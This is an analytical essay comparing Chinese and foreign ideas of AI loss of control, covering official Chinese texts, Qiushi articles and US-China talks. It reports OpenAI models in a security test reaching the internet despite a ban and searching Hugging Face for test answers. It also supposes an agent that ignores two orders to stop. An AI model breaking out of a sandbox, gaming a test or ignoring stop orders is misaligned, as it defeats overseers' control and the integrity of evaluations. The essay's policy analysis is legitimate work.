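Scholars and officials have limited time, and several Chinese authors think attention to one danger takes attention from the other. Liu Fangxi thinks fear of AI itself distracts people from its owners, and Cai Fang wants to leave the singularity until later. The proposed remedies also conflict over money. The pensions and training Cai Fang proposes depend on AI making the economy more productive, and he rejects any attempt to hold the technology back. Liu Yidong wants to stop general AI altogether, which would make many jobs safer but leave less money for people who had already lost theirs.

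In Jiang's sample of European articles, interest in unemployment and in uncontrollable AI declined together, which suggests that the two concerns don't compete for attention. The evidence is weak, because the sample includes only 23 European articles from before 2020.

A stronger reason for taking them together is that job loss can itself lead to loss of control. A company that replaces its junior analysts with an AI agent saves their wages but loses the people who would have become senior analysts and known when the agent was wrong. If Zhang Dandan is right that AI mainly freezes the hiring of beginners, the shortage of competent supervisors will appear some years after the savings. Under Li Qiang's definition, this shortage would be a loss of control even if every system worked as its makers intended, because nobody could oversee the systems effectively. Neither Zhang nor Li draws this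 connection, but it follows fairly directly from combining their views.

Political power also connects jobs and inequality with loss of control. Sun Weiping's "digital poor" can't strike, though Di thinks they could still riot. They would also have little influence over how companies and governments use AI, including how much risk to take with it.

The same remedy sometimes addresses both problems, though less often than one might hope. Under Cai Fang's right of final human decision, if an AI system recommended that a delivery company dismiss 500 couriers, a manager would have to approve the dismissals. The rule would protect the couriers and keep a person in control if she had a week, the records and the authority to refuse, but if she had ten minutes and could only approve, it would protect her own job without achieving either aim.

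## What Chinese and foreign accounts of AI risk share, and where they part

A rule that a human must make the final decision can be satisfied by careful review or by approval without scrutiny. Governments that promise each other to keep people in control of AI can similarly agree on the wording while having different dangers in mind.

People already use the word "superintelligence" in different ways. By late September 2026 Donald Trump was calling AI "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it. An American agency could therefore apply it to a mail-sorting program, while Yang Qingfeng uses the Chinese equivalent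 for something that would end humanity's monopoly on making knowledge. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a third use, by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who took up the American term to complain that companies had spent heavily on AI while productivity stagnated outside the technology sector.

### Official texts from 2024 to 2026

China's official AI safety governance framework has mentioned loss of control since its first version, which a national standards committee published in September 2024. That version listed it among the ethical risks and described much the same scenario that Li Qiang's glossary entry quotes, in which a self-aware machine competes with people for control.

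The second version, of September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and separated risks inherent in the technology (内生), such as flawed models and poor training data, from secondary risks (衍生) that arise when people use it. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, quotes a passage about misuse leading to harm in the real world "and even catastrophic risks". The catastrophe in that passage starts with people misusing AI, not with AI disobeying them.

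Xi Jinping gave his most detailed speech on AI on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He called for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and to always remain under human control. He also encouraged open-source AI and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. Near the end, he linked AI's "staggering speed" to the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

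Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, finds that ending striking because so much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries and foreign business. But he warns against assuming that Xi meant AI escaping human control. In the 2010s, officials who wanted "controllable" AI mostly meant that the Chinese state should control the technology it depended on. The term came to explicitly include human control of AI in the early 2020s, and officials now also use it for industrial systems that go wrong. "Emergency response" may not refer to runaway models either. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with forbidden content.

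*China's Mythos Moment*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, makes the stronger claim that Xi had put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. Sheehan's caution seems better supported. A Xinhua commentary published the day of the speech covered all four of Xi's main points but left out the line about loss of control. Where Xi had said "always under human control", the commentary used the older, vaguer phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控). The state news agency would hardly have left out loss of control if it had been the main message.

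A week later the subject was harder to avoid, because OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan (2026) described the incident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI goes out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*. OpenAI's researchers were testing how well two models could find and exploit security flaws. They had relaxed the safety restrictions to measure the upper limit of the models' ability, but had forbidden direct access to the internet. The models reached the internet anyway, guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and went looking for it. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's desk for the answers.

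Zhong's technical explanation could have come from an American safety researcher. Zhong attributes the models' behavior to too narrow a goal rather than malice, and cites Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the earth into paperclips. Zhong adds that a task can be unsafe even if every sentence the model produces is safe, because an agent can combine thousands of small steps in a way its designers never imagined.

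Zhong then blames the United States for leaving AI to the market, and cites the breakout as an example of the result. The technical explanation doesn't support this very well, because a Chinese laboratory that ran the same test with the same weak isolation could have had the same accident. Stricter American rules might have required better isolation, but Zhong doesn't identify a rule that would have.

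On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six principal risks of AI, including threats to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for slower research on the most advanced models, and Beijing rejected the idea. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, concludes that the Party worries most about losing political control. In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke says she thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that AI will help people tear society apart.

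### The sentence about human survival

Two months later *Qiushi* printed the starkest warning so far, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (2026), probably a pen name. The article describes four challenges, then four weaknesses in present governance, then remedies. The warning comes near the end of the passage on the second challenge, that AI risks spread across borders faster than any one country can contain them.

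Qing begins that passage with deepfakes and biased algorithms, then turns to criminals who used AI to attack water and electricity systems in 2026, and to military systems that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing finds it "more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), Qing writes, AI could develop goals that don't match human expectations, and there might even be major security risks "that threaten human survival". Qing then says that all these risks cross borders, and moves on to the gap between rich and poor countries.

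Qing's one-sentence argument requires only that a machine improve quickly and end up with the wrong goals, whereas the machine in the 2024 framework became self-aware before it tried to take control. Qing's account is much closer to how foreign safety researchers describe the danger, and it avoids Zhao Tingyang's mistake of treating a machine without self-awareness as controllable.

Qing calls for safety "red lines", monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but doesn't ask anyone to pause or slow down. Qing also repeats Xi's words about keeping AI under human control, but doesn't say what the red lines are or what would happen to a company that crossed one. Qing recommends starting international cooperation with subjects that aren't politically sensitive, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster rescue. These might build trust, but they wouldn't do much about a model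 with the wrong goals. Joint risk assessment might do more, but Qing admits that work on it has stalled because the great powers distrust each other.

The word 失控 (loss of control) doesn't appear anywhere in the article, so a count of that word would miss it.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan called Qing's language the strongest on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers understood the key term more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". This is reasonable, because "intelligence explosion" is usually translated as 智能爆炸, while 爆发 can describe any sudden surge, including one in sales. If so, Qing may mean a period of rapid progress rather than a machine that keeps redesigning itself. But the rest of the sentence is about unexpected goals and human survival, which makes it more likely that Qing means an intelligence explosion.

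As jacquesthibs notes, others may regard the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the first part, including the warning, and linked to the remedies. This is decent evidence that the editors meant the warning, but weak evidence about whether any ministry plans to act on it.

The Party's theory journals don't have a single view either. In June, *Red Flag Manuscript*, another Party theory journal, published Yang Jianlei's (2026) *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI gets, the more we need what?"), which describes AI as a production tool without independent consciousness. Yang classed panic about machines replacing people among misconceptions that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The two articles don't strictly contradict each other, since a tool without consciousness could still threaten human survival. But an official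 who had read only the June article would probably treat that danger as a low priority.

### Did scholars put these ideas there?

The phrase "always under human control" is the best evidence that an academic idea reached China's top leaders. Sheehan believes it first appeared in ethical norms issued in 2021 by a science ministry expert committee chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. It reappeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, his speech of July 2026, and then Qing's article. The phrase does seem to have passed from scholars to leaders, although it started in a ministry's committee, and outsiders don't know whether Xue or an official drafted it.

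The evidence for other ideas is weaker. Yang Jianlei wants AI to be a system that extends people's abilities and the will of society, not another "mind" independent of humans. The computer scientist Li Guojie wrote much the same thing in the same year. One may have borrowed from the other, or both may have used a phrase already in use.

Qing names no scholar, so the article's sources are uncertain. The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965, and many people have repeated it since. Qing may also have drawn on a Chinese source, since Zeng Yi had warned *People's Daily* readers about badly aligned goals in January, ten months before Qing's article. Zhong names four people with views on the danger, none of them Chinese: Bostrom, Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun. Nothing in these texts resembles Zhao's "ontological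 event" or Yang Qingfeng's ruptures. Chinese philosophers have written the most ambitious accounts of superintelligence, but those accounts seem to have had the least influence on official language.

Influence also runs in the other direction. In a July speech, Xi asked how people should get along with machines once machines begin to think. In August, Tang Shiqi of Peking University published an essay with that exact question as its title. Tang's argument about human cruelty is his own, but the speech gave him a good reason to write it then. Sheehan expects many people in the Chinese system to use Xi's words in the same way, including in applications for large grants. There may therefore be many more articles on loss of control in 2027, even if nobody has become more worried about it.

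### Four points of comparison

In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project criticised a growing belief among Western researchers that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging, and argued that they differ fundamentally. One can find support for both views, because the answer depends heavily on which Chinese and foreign accounts one compares.

| Account | Cause of the danger | Who loses control | Most urgent harm | Main remedy |
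|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao Tingyang and Yang Qingfeng | Machines stop being tools | Humanity | Humanity loses its central place | A world political order (Zhao); machines that put humans first (Yang) |
| Liu Fangxi and Wang Shuixing | Capital owns the machines | Workers and the majority | Unemployment and exploitation | Change who owns AI |
| Qing Yuan | Fast-changing technology, misuse and rivalry between states | Single states, and possibly humanity | No clear ranking | Red lines, monitoring and international cooperation |
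| Foreign scientists who want to halt superintelligence | Nobody knows how to make it safe | Humanity | Irreversible loss of control | A ban until it is safe |

The sharpest disagreement about why AI is dangerous is between Chinese authors. Qing and the foreign scientists now hold fairly similar views, but Liu Fangxi disagrees with both. Liu could read Qing's warning as another case of blaming the machine for what its owners do.

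Chinese officials and foreign researchers differ more seriously over **who loses control**. Suppose a chatbot gives millions of people an accurate account of a protest that the authorities have kept out of the news. A state security official could call this a loss of control, since the system threatens political order and its makers failed to restrain it. Most foreign safety researchers would say the chatbot had only answered users' questions. Both could agree that AI must be "controllable" but test a model for opposite behaviors.

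It is easy to misjudge how urgent Qing considers the threat to survival. Qing calls it "more alarming" than deepfakes or misuse but gives it one sentence, while inequality between countries gets its own heading and statistics. Citing the World Bank, Qing writes that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. China counts itself as a developing country and makes many of the remaining models, so other developing countries must have even less than those figures suggest. Qing may believe that extinction would be worse than inequality but still want to deal with inequality first because it already exists.

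The accounts conflict most over **remedies**. In September, American company leaders proposed slowing down, whereas Zhong had written in July that people must on no account refuse to develop or use AI. Many Chinese authors hold this view seriously. Xi spoke of preventing "new historical injustice in AI", and Sheehan connects the phrase to the official history in which China missed the industrial revolution and foreign powers humiliated it. Someone who believes that history would see a pause proposed by the leading country as a way to keep its lead.

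### Losing control without a machine gaining it

Mueller and Snell propose defining control as setting goals and achieving them, which offers one way to connect the social and technical meanings. Under this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. On 6 May 2010, for example, automated trading helped wipe close to a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, before most of them recovered. The traders and exchanges lost control, but no program gained any, as each program was reacting to the others.

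A Marxist would recognise this as the kind of power that "rules over us" in Chen Junkun's quotation from Marx and Engels, and an engineer would see a failure of interacting systems. They could examine such an incident together by asking whose goals stopped being met and whether anyone else's were met instead.

The answers would often differ from case to case. When an app speeds up a courier's deliveries, she loses control and the company gains it. When OpenAI's models broke out, the company lost control and the models briefly controlled someone else's servers. The remedies differ too, since the courier needs a say over the app, while the trading programs needed an automatic halt. Asking the question would stop people from assuming that every loss of control has the same remedy, as both Marxists and engineers sometimes do.

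### Cooperation without agreement on the cause

People can support the same response to AI risk without sharing a theory of it. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Its signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry, who probably disagree on most other issues. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's best-known computer scientists, also signed it.

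Their signatures are good evidence that senior Chinese scientists take the danger seriously, since signing brought them no obvious advantage at home. China's government, however, hasn't endorsed a ban, and it rejected even the milder American proposal to slow down.

Chinese and foreign scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 also agreed that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive their makers. But the scientists who attend such meetings are already worried about AI, and they don't run the companies. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". American companies are pursuing self-improvement too, so the divide here is between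 the scientists at these meetings and the industry in both countries.

When the American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, each had its own account of the main danger. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. Six months later the two presidents reached their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, which didn't require a theory of superintelligence or a view on who should own AI.

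The talks of 2026 have followed the second model more than the first. On 26 September the two governments agreed to set up a formal AI dialogue, with another session planned for November. Axios reported that they would also have a channel for AI incidents. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that the two countries would do "some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting gave few details, and Voice of America found no written statement from the talks that mentioned the military agreement. An unwritten agreement still has some value, but neither side can show that the other has broken it.

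If China and the United States shared an incident channel, they could both agree to report "loss of control" and still report different events. For example, an agent from a Chinese company might delete a customer's records in Singapore and ignore two orders to stop before an engineer cuts it off. A Chinese official might report this, because it is a loss of control under Li Qiang's broad definition. An American official using the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition would not, because the company regained control easily. After a year, China might have reported forty incidents and the United States none, and each could accuse the other of bad faith.

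The two governments could avoid this without settling the definition by listing the events that require a report, such as an agent copying itself to another company's servers or continuing to act after an order to stop. Qi Haotian's proposed crisis form is similar, in that a Marxist and an engineer would fill it in the same way. Thorbecke likewise wants Beijing to cooperate on the threats that both sides can agree on.

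This approach works less well for decisions about how fast to build AI and who may have it. A government can't use a list of incidents to decide whether to allow a more powerful model next year. For these decisions, the different causes that the accounts identify lead to different remedies, as in the disagreement over open-source models.

The positions on open source could still change. Xi encouraged open source in a July speech, but ten days earlier Reuters had reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, as ChinaTalk noted. Such limits would bring Chinese practice closer to that of American companies that restrict their strongest systems, whether they were meant to prevent misuse or protect a commercial lead.

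A bargain might also make a slowdown easier for China to accept. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. Leading AI countries could offer chips, models and training to those that accepted limits on the most dangerous research, which would answer part of Xi's complaint about historical injustice. Su and Jia's objection to nuclear-style controls on software would apply here too. Inspectors could track advanced chips instead of software, but the bargain would require the United States to offer China some of the chips whose export it now restricts.
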